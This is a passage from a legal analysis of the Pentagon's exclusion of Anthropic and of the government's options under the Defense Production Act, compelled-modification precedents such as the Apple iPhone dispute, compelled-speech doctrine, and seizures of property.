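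The majority was also more lenient about procedure. In its view, Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's possible uses of Claude before choosing "a clean break." Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice, but the Pentagon sent a fuller notice on March 19, considered the company's response, and refused on June 3 to change its decision. The majority held that any earlier error was therefore harmless, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the decision.

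Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech supporting more regulation of AI.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and judges often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones beside it. She concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." The list only partly supports her reading, because it also includes "extract data," which contains no reference to malice.

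She warned that if the Pentagon later makes a demand that Anthropic's replacement dislikes, that company will have to agree or risk the same designation. The majority's definition makes this a real possibility. Every leading developer trains its models to decline some requests and decides what goes into the next version, so nearly all of them could fall under a definition that ignores motive. A supplier would then be protected by the requirement that exclusion be necessary, but the majority gave the secretary considerable room to decide whether it is.

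### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts' readings of the statutes do not conflict. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an adversary that might subvert a system, while the appeals court decided that it was a person that might manipulate one. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute. Neither court can overrule the other, because appeals from Lin go to the Ninth Circuit and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under Section 4713.

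The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because only Lin reviewed the order requiring companies that didn't use Claude in their military work to cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term might explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it hardly explains that order. The judges also seem to have focused on different speech. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin looked mainly at the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands.

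But Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the determination that the appeals court upheld. It is hard to believe that he had an unlawful motive for one and a lawful motive for the other. The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, and she relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given a company notice before labeling it a Chinese military company.

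A higher court may have to settle these questions. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed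 rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts turn down most such petitions.

### What contractors have to do

For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and the work other companies do for it, but it cannot forbid those companies to use Claude for other work. A manufacturer could therefore use Claude to write software for airlines but not for a military aircraft.

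Many companies would struggle to separate their military work from their civilian work. A contractor may sell the same product to both kinds of customer, and Claude may have written some of the product's code months ago. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about Anthropic-assisted work already built into their products. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts after the February orders.

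After Lin's March injunction, the administration removed the labels it covered and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the other designation stayed in force, so contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported.

The September ruling gave contractors more reason to be cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. If tracking every use of Claude costs more than replacing it, a contractor may drop it even from civilian work. The Pentagon could then achieve part of what Hegseth's unlawful ban would have done without ordering it. Anthropic's rapid sales growth during 2026 suggests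 this had not happened on a large scale by the fall, although most of that growth came before the appeals court ruled.

Other suppliers have reason to worry about the precedent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting the company, as had retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Thayer was the only outside party to file a brief supporting the government.

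### What exclusion achieved

The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two restrictions, but Anthropic kept its terms and went to court. The Pentagon was still negotiating the day after it signed the exclusion. By then it had used its main threat and could only offer to reverse it.

If the Pentagon mainly wanted to avoid depending on a supplier that might object, exclusion helped more. The Pentagon had a legal basis for removing Claude, and other developers were willing to sell on its terms. Exclusion also showed those developers what could happen if they publicly refused. Lin concluded that officials meant to make an example of Anthropic, but it is hard to tell whether this changed any other developer's terms.

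The phase-out also showed how much the military relied on Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security and, in the same post, told it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government can reply that even risky software takes time to replace. But the power to exclude a supplier does not include the power to make it keep working, and Hegseth cited no statute for that part of his order, though Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

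Anthropic's Mythos model then gave the government a new reason to deal with the company. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it spent substantial resources on securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Agencies including the NSA reportedly deployed Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just excluded Anthropic as a security risk.

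Lin treated these contacts as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. An explanation more charitable to the government is that an agency might trust a model to look for software flaws but not to help run a military operation. The government submitted no evidence for that distinction. In her August ruling, Lin noted that the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and nothing in her account suggests that the company had dropped either restriction.

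## Ordering supply under the Defense Production Act

Excluding a developer from government business also deprives the government of the developer's product. A president who needs the product can instead order the company to supply it under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have routinely used Title I for goods that companies already sell. Whether it covers products that a company has never sold or doesn't want to make is much less certain, because so few suppliers have challenged an order in court.

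### What Title I authorizes

The main provision, section 4511(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the president require a company to perform defense contracts ahead of all others. He can also require anyone he finds capable to accept and perform those contracts, so a company can't avoid the priority by declining the order. A separate power lets him allocate goods, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense requires.

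Some of the wording favors suppliers. The president can compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority," which suggests that Congress had in mind companies with customers waiting. The provision also excludes employment contracts, so although the government could give Anthropic an order, it could not use Title I to make a particular researcher work there.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's "general distribution" in that market, so the government could argue that an order giving one agency access to one model doesn't need them.

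Presidents have delegated these powers to different departments according to industry, and each department writes its own rules. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due for publication on December 4, covers energy. The Commerce Department's rules cover most other industrial goods and services and would apply to an AI model. The Pentagon can place orders under the Commerce rules.

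### How a company receives and answers an order

A priority order, also called a rated order, must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the recipient has to follow the Commerce Department's rules. Orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over unrated orders.

Under section 700.13 of the rules, the company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, although an emergency order can require an answer within hours. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days in February, which was shorter than either normal period.

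The company must normally accept. It can't charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but prior commitments to ordinary customers are no excuse. It may also reject an order, with written reasons, on several other grounds. These matter most for AI:

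- The buyer won't or can't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment."
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed."
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

The Commerce Department can override any of these grounds for refusal by directing the company to accept the order. Danger is not a listed ground, so a developer that withholds a model because hackers might misuse it would have to base its objection on one that is.

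A company that accepts a rated order must reschedule its other work and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A cloud company hosting the model would then have to give the work priority too. A company that refuses without a valid ground risks a fine, a prison term and a court injunction.

Customers who have to wait can't recover damages from a company that complied with an order under the act. Section 707 rules out liability for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that this covers breach-of-contract claims by commercial customers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that even informal government requests for priority during the Vietnam War could excuse late deliveries of airliners. But the company bears its other losses.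 In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for the cost of settling veterans' claims.

### Faster access to a model on sale

The easiest case is an agency that wants more capacity on a commercial model, and Rozenshtein considers the authority for this well established. But the agency would get the same restrictions as other customers, because the rules only prevent a developer from giving the government worse terms and don't entitle it to better ones. If an agency placed a priority order for Claude, the usage policy would therefore still apply.

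A priority order might have suited the White House in April 2026, when officials worried that new Mythos partners would use up computing time the government needed. It would have put agencies ahead of the partners without limiting how many Anthropic could add. It would not have addressed the White House's security objection to adding partners.

### The same model without the usage policy

If the Pentagon had ordered Claude without the two disputed restrictions, Anthropic could have rejected the order because the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms. The Pentagon might have replied that Anthropic had no regular terms, since it had written a looser usage policy for the military. But Anthropic had kept those two restrictions throughout its dealings with the government, so they seem to qualify as regular terms.

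The Commerce Department could then have directed Anthropic to accept the order. That would have removed the company's grounds for refusing under the regulation, but a department can't use its own regulation to give itself a power that Congress never granted. A court would still have had to decide what the statute allows.

The government's best argument relies on the phrase "upon such conditions." If the president can allocate a service on whatever conditions he considers necessary, one condition could be that the supplier doesn't restrict lawful uses. The developer's best answer is that the phrase is part of a power to divide up scarce goods. The Commerce rules generally reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders would not meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the civilian supply. The Pentagon already had Claude, and its complaint was about the contract rather than a shortage.

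Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favors the government, but he quotes Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." The developer would invoke the major questions doctrine against such ambiguous text. The government can answer that Congress plainly wrote this statute to let presidents direct private industry. That answer is fairly strong when an order changes only the terms of sale, but it weakens the more the order demands something different from what the company already supplies.

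Much would depend on how the judges read the statute. The D.C. Circuit majority that upheld Anthropic's exclusion gave "manipulate" its broad dictionary meaning, and judges who read "conditions" as broadly would probably side with the government. Judge Lin read a similar law in light of the threats Congress was worried about, and might well ask what purpose Congress meant allocation to serve.

### A model that the developer has never sold

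A developer that offers a model to nobody has no price list or standard contract for it, so it can't object that an agency rejects its regular terms. But the rule against discrimination compares a rated order with comparable ordinary orders, and without any of those, neither side has a benchmark for the price or the permitted uses. The agency could borrow the terms of the developer's most similar product, but the developer would reply that it withheld the new model because it was not similar enough.

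The table shows how the grounds for rejection change as more customers get access.

| Ground for rejecting the order | Model on general sale | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Model withheld from every customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer won't meet regular terms | Available if the agency refuses the usage policy | Arguable, since the partner terms were new | Hard to use without any terms |
| Item not supplied | Not available | Weak, since partners were buying it | Strong |
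| Made only for own use, no orders in two years | Not available | Not available | Depends on why the developer built it |

Whether a withheld model is "an item not supplied" depends on how one describes the item. An agency would describe it as access to the developer's models, a service the company performs every day, and treat the new model as the latest version. The developer would describe it as a distinct system with abilities that nothing on sale has. If the developer has publicly explained why the model is unusually dangerous, that explanation is good evidence for the narrower description.

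Refusing an order on the ground that the model is only for the developer's own use is less reliable. Developers use new models internally before release, but Anthropic paused its frontier releases in November 2026 only until its misuse classifiers improved. An agency could argue that a model awaiting release was never meant only for the company's own use. A developer would have a stronger case if it had built the model solely to help train other models.

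If a supplier makes an item for its own use but has sold some of it in the previous two years, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or the share of its production that it sold in that period, whichever is greater. For a model like Mythos Preview, the limit might be the number of tokens the partners had bought, though nobody has applied the rule to AI.

If the Commerce Department overrode all these objections, the parties would again argue over what the statute allows. The government would point out that the president may compel anyone "capable" of performing, and a developer is plainly capable of giving access to a model it already runs. The word doesn't require an earlier sale. According to Baker's research, which Rozenshtein summarizes, agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security already believe they can make companies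 accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker doubts this, writing that if Congress intended it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

The developer could also argue from the phrase about assuring priority that, if nobody else has ordered the model, a government order has no other order to take priority over. The government could reply that customers compete for chips and engineers as well as for models, and that its order would take priority over every other use of them.

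The allocation power avoids some of these difficulties, because a company generally has to comply with an allocation order and can't use the optional grounds for rejecting a rated order. A model with capabilities no other model has is scarce in an obvious sense. The developer would answer that the president can only allocate a supply that exists, and that it isn't supplying the model to anyone.

No court has ruled on any of this. The government's case looks strongest when the developer already supplies the model to a few outside customers and the agency wants the same kind of access, as with Mythos Preview. An order for a model that nobody outside the company has used is harder to defend than an order to drop a usage policy, but the developer would at least have an existing system to supply.

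### A retrained model

An order to retrain a model to remove its refusals would require the developer to supply something it has not made. The government's best textual support for such an order is the act's definition of "services," which includes work needed to develop a critical technology item. Developers train models as part of their business, so an official could describe retraining as a service they already perform.

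This argument is weak because the definition covers almost any technical work. If meeting the definition were enough, the president could order any capable company to develop any technology he considered critical, and Baker's objection and the major questions doctrine would both apply with more force. An order to train the model that Anthropic postponed in November would have the same weakness. Retraining also raises a First Amendment question about whether the government would be making the developer express values it rejects.

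A developer that lost in court would still have some control over the schedule. Under the rules, a supplier that can't meet a delivery date must reject it and offer the earliest date it can meet, and officials would find it hard to check a developer's estimate of how long retraining takes. If key researchers resigned, retraining could genuinely take longer.

### How presidents have used the act

During the Korean War, the government used Title I to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The producers were selling their ordinary goods, and officials decided which buyers got them. This is good precedent for allocating scarce goods, but it is of little use when a supplier objects to the buyer's plans. According to Baker, the government has barely used the allocation power since.

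Priority orders, by contrast, are routine. Haynes Boone cites a Government Accountability Office count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, or roughly 1,000 a day. Defense suppliers generally want these contracts, and the rating determines only which customer's order is filled first.

In a few cases, suppliers were reluctant to sell. In January 2001, natural gas companies did not want to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. President Clinton used the act to make them continue, and President Bush briefly extended the order. The sellers were worried about getting paid, not about what the utility would do with the gas.

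3M was in a position closer to Anthropic's in April 2020. The Trump administration invoked the act to obtain the company's N95 masks and asked 3M to stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected that stopping these exports would have humanitarian consequences. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import more masks from its factories in China and keep exporting to Canada and Latin America.

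The best-known order of the pandemic went to General Motors. On March 27, 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make the company accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators, and complained that GM was "wasting time." GM had already agreed to build ventilators with Ventec, a company that made them, and was arranging production at a plant in Indiana. Twelve days after the order, the government announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines. The order may have hurried the negotiations, but it is weak evidence that a president can demand a product a company doesn't normally make, because GM was already planning to make ventilators and no court decided whether it could have refused.

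The government has formally used the act on AI developers once, for a much milder purpose than compelling supply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required them to report on their training runs, on the protection of their weights and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information about industry. Republicans called even this "overreach," and Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This use of the act makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. It is poor evidence about Title I, since reporting on a model is a much smaller burden on a company than supplying it against its will.

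Much of the act's recent growth has been in spending. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for using the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal year 2020. Companies usually accept subsidies willingly, so this spending has done little to establish what a president can do to a company that refuses an order.

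### An expiry date of December 11, 2026

The Title I powers are in force in early December 2026 but are due to expire on December 11. They had been due to expire on September 30, but a government funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1, extended them. The House passed the bill that day by 370 votes to 48, and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

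Most of the act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, before Congress revived them for another year. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that the 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years. A House bill would now renew the powers until 2031 but narrow Title I.

During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but companies must still carry out existing ones. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under existing umbrella contracts, which let them order goods as needs arise. If so, a developer with such a contract would be more exposed to rated orders during a lapse than one that had never worked for the government. The Act's protection against claims from customers whose orders are displaced does not expire.

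The act's expiry on December 11 gives an unwilling developer a reason to wait. If an agency sent it an ordinary DO order in the first week of December, the developer's 15 working days to answer would run past that date. The act preserves obligations "entered into" before it expires, and a developer that had not yet answered could argue that it had not entered into any obligation.

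## Ordering a company to change what it has built

A court that orders a company to hand over a finished product can check almost at once whether the company has complied. An order to build or alter a product, called compelled modification, is harder to justify and enforce because the judge has to decide whether the law lets the government choose the company's work, how much work is reasonable, and whether the company has done it properly. American courts have long hesitated to force anyone to do work that requires "skill, personal labor, and cultivated judgment," as the Supreme Court put it in 1870. Apple (2016) quoted that phrase in a brief against the FBI, which wanted the company to write software to help agents unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. That dispute is the closest American precedent for an order to retrain an AI model.

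### The All Writs Act

No statute specifically required a phone maker to unlock a phone, so the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Such an order must be "necessary or appropriate" in aid of the court's jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." The government argued that a court could order the manufacturer to help because a search warrant is useless if agents can't open what they have permission to search.

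The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents wanted to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed on a line, and the telephone company refused to help them put it where the suspects wouldn't notice. The Supreme Court upheld an order making the company help. Judges now take three questions from the decision:

1. How closely is the company connected to the case?
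2. Is the burden on the company reasonable?
3. Is its help necessary?

The telephone company had weak arguments on all three. The suspects were using its lines. The company regularly used pen registers itself, and the government would pay its costs. The agents had found nowhere else to install the device without alerting the suspects.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. Agents seized an iPhone that the county had issued to one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. It had a numeric passcode, and its software could erase the data after ten wrong guesses.

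On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search Farook's phone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that the software added between guesses, so that a computer could try one combination after another. Apple had to write the new software so that it would run only on Farook's phone, and it could keep the phone on its own premises while agents worked remotely.

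Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write new code, document it, develop encryption procedures and test the result, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and offered to pay reasonable costs. Apple had a weak case if labor was the only burden that counted.

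Apple argued that the software's danger was a burden too, calling it "too dangerous to build" in the motion reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016). An Apple engineer said that someone with enough access could adapt the software to another phone of the same model within minutes. The government replied that a modified copy would need a new electronic signature from Apple before any iPhone would run it, so a thief couldn't use it on another phone. But other investigators could ask a court to make Apple adapt and sign it again. The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that he would "of course" seek similar orders in future cases.

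The two sides also disagreed about whether a court had ever made a company write software. The government cited a 1980 ruling that required a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple answered that a technician had typed commands into a teletypewriter to use a tracing function the company already had. In a similar case from 1979, the programming took less than a minute. Apple's argument was stronger, because switching on an existing function is more like handing over a product than designing one.

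In a footnote to its brief, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California suggested that Apple could avoid changing its software itself by giving the FBI its source code and signing key. Elsewhere in the brief, the office called these "the keys to the kingdom." Apple took the suggestion as a threat. The code and key might not have helped the FBI, since Apple's engineer had said that outsiders would not know enough about the company's software to make the changes. Similarly, a government that demanded an AI model's weights instead of a retrained model would avoid forcing anyone to work but would need its own experts.

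### The refusal in New York

Thirteen days after Pym's order, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a drug case, refusing a smaller request than the one Pym had granted (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). Apple could already unlock the phone, which ran an older operating system, and had unlocked phones under court orders at least 70 times. The ruling is therefore only indirect precedent on forcing a company to create something new.

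Orenstein's main concern was the separation of powers. Congress had passed detailed laws on which companies must help investigators, including a 1994 law on wiretapping, and none of them required this kind of help. The Obama administration had considered asking Congress for the power, but on the day prosecutors asked Orenstein for the order, it announced that it would not. The government argued that a court could order anything Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein replied that on this reading a court could issue such an order even if every member of Congress had just voted against a bill to allow it. He also decided all three questions from the telephone case in Apple's favor.

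This reasoning would help an AI developer less against the Defense Production Act, because that law does grant a power to compel. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had, though he adds that judges may still be reluctant to make a company build something that fundamentally conflicts with its own product.

### How the case ended

Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. On March 20, two days before the hearing, an outside vendor showed FBI leaders a way to unlock the phone. The government told the court the next day, and on March 28 it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. It dropped the New York case in April after someone supplied the passcode.

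The FBI's sudden success raised the question of whether officials had told the truth when they said they needed Apple. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that they had told the truth, because the bureau had no working method at the time. But the unit responsible for the phone had not asked the FBI's trusted vendors for help. The head of another unit began contacting them only after a meeting on February 11, five days before Pym's order, although he knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. He said the vendor finished the work after he asked it to prioritize the project. The FBI later told the inspectors that the vendor had developed the method on its own.

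The head of the first unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go forward, and asked his colleague why he had brought in the vendor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that the unit head knew of a solution and kept quiet because he wanted a court ruling against Apple. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had hidden a method, but concluded that his unit had not pursued every option.

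The same conflict of interest could arise with AI. An official who wants a precedent for compelling developers has little reason to look hard for alternatives, and a judge deciding whether an order is necessary depends largely on officials' accounts of the alternatives.

### Yahoo and Lavabit

Unlike Apple, Yahoo had to fight its order in secret. In 2007 the government ordered it to help monitor the communications of people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, and in April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered it to comply. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. After twelve weeks Yahoo would have owed about $7.2 billion, roughly its revenue for 2008. It began complying in May while it appealed, and it lost the appeal in August. The public learned about the threatened fine only in 2014.

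Lavabit was a small encrypted email service. In June 2013 the FBI sought data about one of its users, later identified as Edward Snowden, who had leaked classified documents. The owner, Ladar Levison, eventually offered to collect the data himself, for a fee, using code he would write. The government instead demanded Lavabit's private encryption keys, which could expose every customer's traffic. When a judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys, he delivered them as an 11-page printout in 4-point type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable electronic copy. Levison gave in after two days and shut down the service, which made the keys useless for future surveillance. An appeals court upheld the penalties in 2014. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California later cited that decision when it raised the possibility of demanding Apple's signing key.

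### Apple and the UK

The British government has the express power that the FBI lacked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can send a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to build or keep the ability to hand over data. CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* notes that a notice does not itself authorize access to anyone's account.

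Apple received a UK technical capability notice in January 2025 concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys for cloud backups on users' own devices, so Apple can't read the backups even if it receives a lawful request, according to The Record. Apple removed the feature from the UK in February instead of weakening it. New users lost access first, and existing users had some time to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

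Removing Advanced Data Protection in Britain could not fully satisfy the notice, which reportedly covered users worldwide. Computer Weekly reported that the notice also covered data outside that feature, citing a tribunal document that rested on "assumed facts" because the notice was secret. But the removal did help the government, because Apple now holds the keys to more of its British customers' data and can hand that data over.

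Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which reviews the use of surveillance powers. After putting diplomatic pressure on Britain, the United States announced in August 2025 that the UK had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The Home Office then sent a second notice, which reportedly made the same demand but only for British users, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

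Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, according to CyberInsider, which cites the Financial Times. The complaint became public when the tribunal notified two campaign groups that had brought their own case. One of them, Liberty (2026), announced it on August 4. Eighteen months after the first notice, the British government was still not publicly known to have gained the access it wanted, and Apple's British customers still lacked the feature.

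### Retraining as compelled speech

Apple also argued that the FBI's order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to write code that expressed a message it rejected. An AI developer could make the same argument against an order to remove a model's trained refusals.

The free-speech argument against ordering a developer to change its model starts from the rule that the government can't make people express views they reject. In 1943, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. Choosing what to include or leave out can also be expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content rules to users' feeds. A developer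 makes similar choices when it writes principles for a model and trains it to follow them. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) describes a model's trained values as arguably "expressive choices."

The government could answer a developer's free-speech objection mostly with arguments from its 2016 brief against Apple. Prosecutors argued that the order compelled conduct and affected speech only incidentally. They relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters even if their law schools objected to military policy. The schools could still criticize the military, and nobody would mistake a recruiter's views for theirs. An AI developer could similarly denounce an order while complying with it. Prosecutors also argued that Apple's code would have no public audience,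 and a military model's answers would likewise go mainly to the government.

Prosecutors argued that Apple's code was less expressive than a parade or a newsletter. That part of their reply is weaker against an AI developer, because a language model can write a newsletter. The strength of the developer's free speech claim may therefore depend on the task. Refusing to let a model write propaganda looks more like an editorial decision than refusing to let it label targets in a drone's camera feed does.

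Several justices also questioned how far *Moody* should extend. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Anthropic could answer that people at the company chose its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that training a model to follow them would only carry out that choice. It would have more trouble defending refusals that nobody intended, such as some of those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have run into in 2025.

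A later ruling was less favorable to developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But the case was about liability for harm. A developer resisting retraining would be defending its own training decisions, which a court could protect even if it did not protect all of the model's output.

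Even if the developer's choices are protected speech, the government could win by showing a strong enough need. National security is a powerful interest, but officials would have to explain why they could not buy the model they want from another company. Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" would make that difficult to explain.

The law may also give developers a reason to build restrictions into the system instead of writing them into the contract. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI did this in its February agreement with the Pentagon, building in protections similar to those Anthropic had demanded and arranging for its own staff to work alongside government personnel. If the Pentagon later wanted the protections removed, it would need engineers to change the system, because deleting a clause from the contract would not be enough.

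Lee and colleagues go further, arguing that removing trained safeguards produces "a fundamentally different system" whose behavior is unpredictable. This argument would support treating a retrained model as a new product, but it is too sweeping. Claude Gov has looser restrictions, which shows that some changes are manageable when the developer is willing to make them.

### Telling compliance from poor work

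If the government won in court, the judge would still have to decide whether the developer had obeyed. The order to Apple listed three functions, and an agent could have tested each one on a spare phone. Levison's tiny printout was plainly inadequate, because the FBI needed keys it could load into a computer. An order to "remove the model's refusals" has no test that simple.

The judge could set a target, such as answering 98 percent of 1,000 requests. But the developer could meet the target with a model that answers nearly everything badly. If the judge also required good answers, someone would have to decide how good they should be. Suppose willing engineers would have produced a model that completes 80 percent of test tasks correctly, while reluctant ones deliver a model that completes 75 percent. An evaluator would have a good chance of detecting the difference with about 1,100 tasks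 for each model.

But the evaluator would have only one of the two models, because nobody would have built the better one. The original model is a poor comparison, since it refused many of these tasks. Retraining can also damage a model's other abilities even when everyone tries their best.

Contempt law would resolve much of this doubt in the developer's favor. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court drew on the traditional rule that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the conduct was wrongful. A judge could appoint an expert to inspect training records and question engineers, and internal messages might reveal deliberate sabotage. But an engineer who follows every instruction and stops suggesting improvements would leave little evidence.

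### When companies comply, litigate or withdraw

Apple routinely unlocked phones as long as courts asked it only to use tools it already had. It began to object after Judge Orenstein declined, in October 2015, to rule without hearing from the company, and it fought most publicly when Judge Pym ordered it to write new software. The amount of work explains little of this, because even 40 person-weeks was trivial for Apple. Complying would have created a tool that investigators were certain to request again. An AI developer would have the same worry about a retrained model, which other agencies and governments could demand once it existed.

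A company can litigate before complying only if it can afford any fines that build up in the meantime. Apple faced no daily fine while Pym considered its objections, but Yahoo could have owed a year's revenue within three months, so it complied while it appealed. For an AI developer, much would depend on whether a judge suspended the order during the case. The public record leaves out companies that quietly obey secret orders, so it probably makes resistance look more common than it is.

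Apple lost little because it withdrew one optional feature, only in the UK, and kept selling iPhones there. Levison gave up his whole business, which depended on a promise of privacy that he could no longer keep. A large AI developer would probably not close, but it might withdraw a single model instead of retraining it. The government would then lose access to even the restricted version, though the weights would still exist on the developer's servers.

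## Taking possession of a company or its property

If a developer withdraws a model instead of changing it, the government could try to seize the weights. In a seizure, the government takes possession of a private business or its property, operates it, and owes the owner compensation. American presidents did this dozens of times between 1917 and 1952. Most of those seizures settled labor disputes and left the managers in their jobs, so they are imperfect precedents for taking a model from managers who don't want to supply it.

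### The record from 1917 to 1952

Justice Felix Frankfurter listed earlier seizures in his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court case that ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The table shows the best-known of these, plus the wartime takeover of radio.

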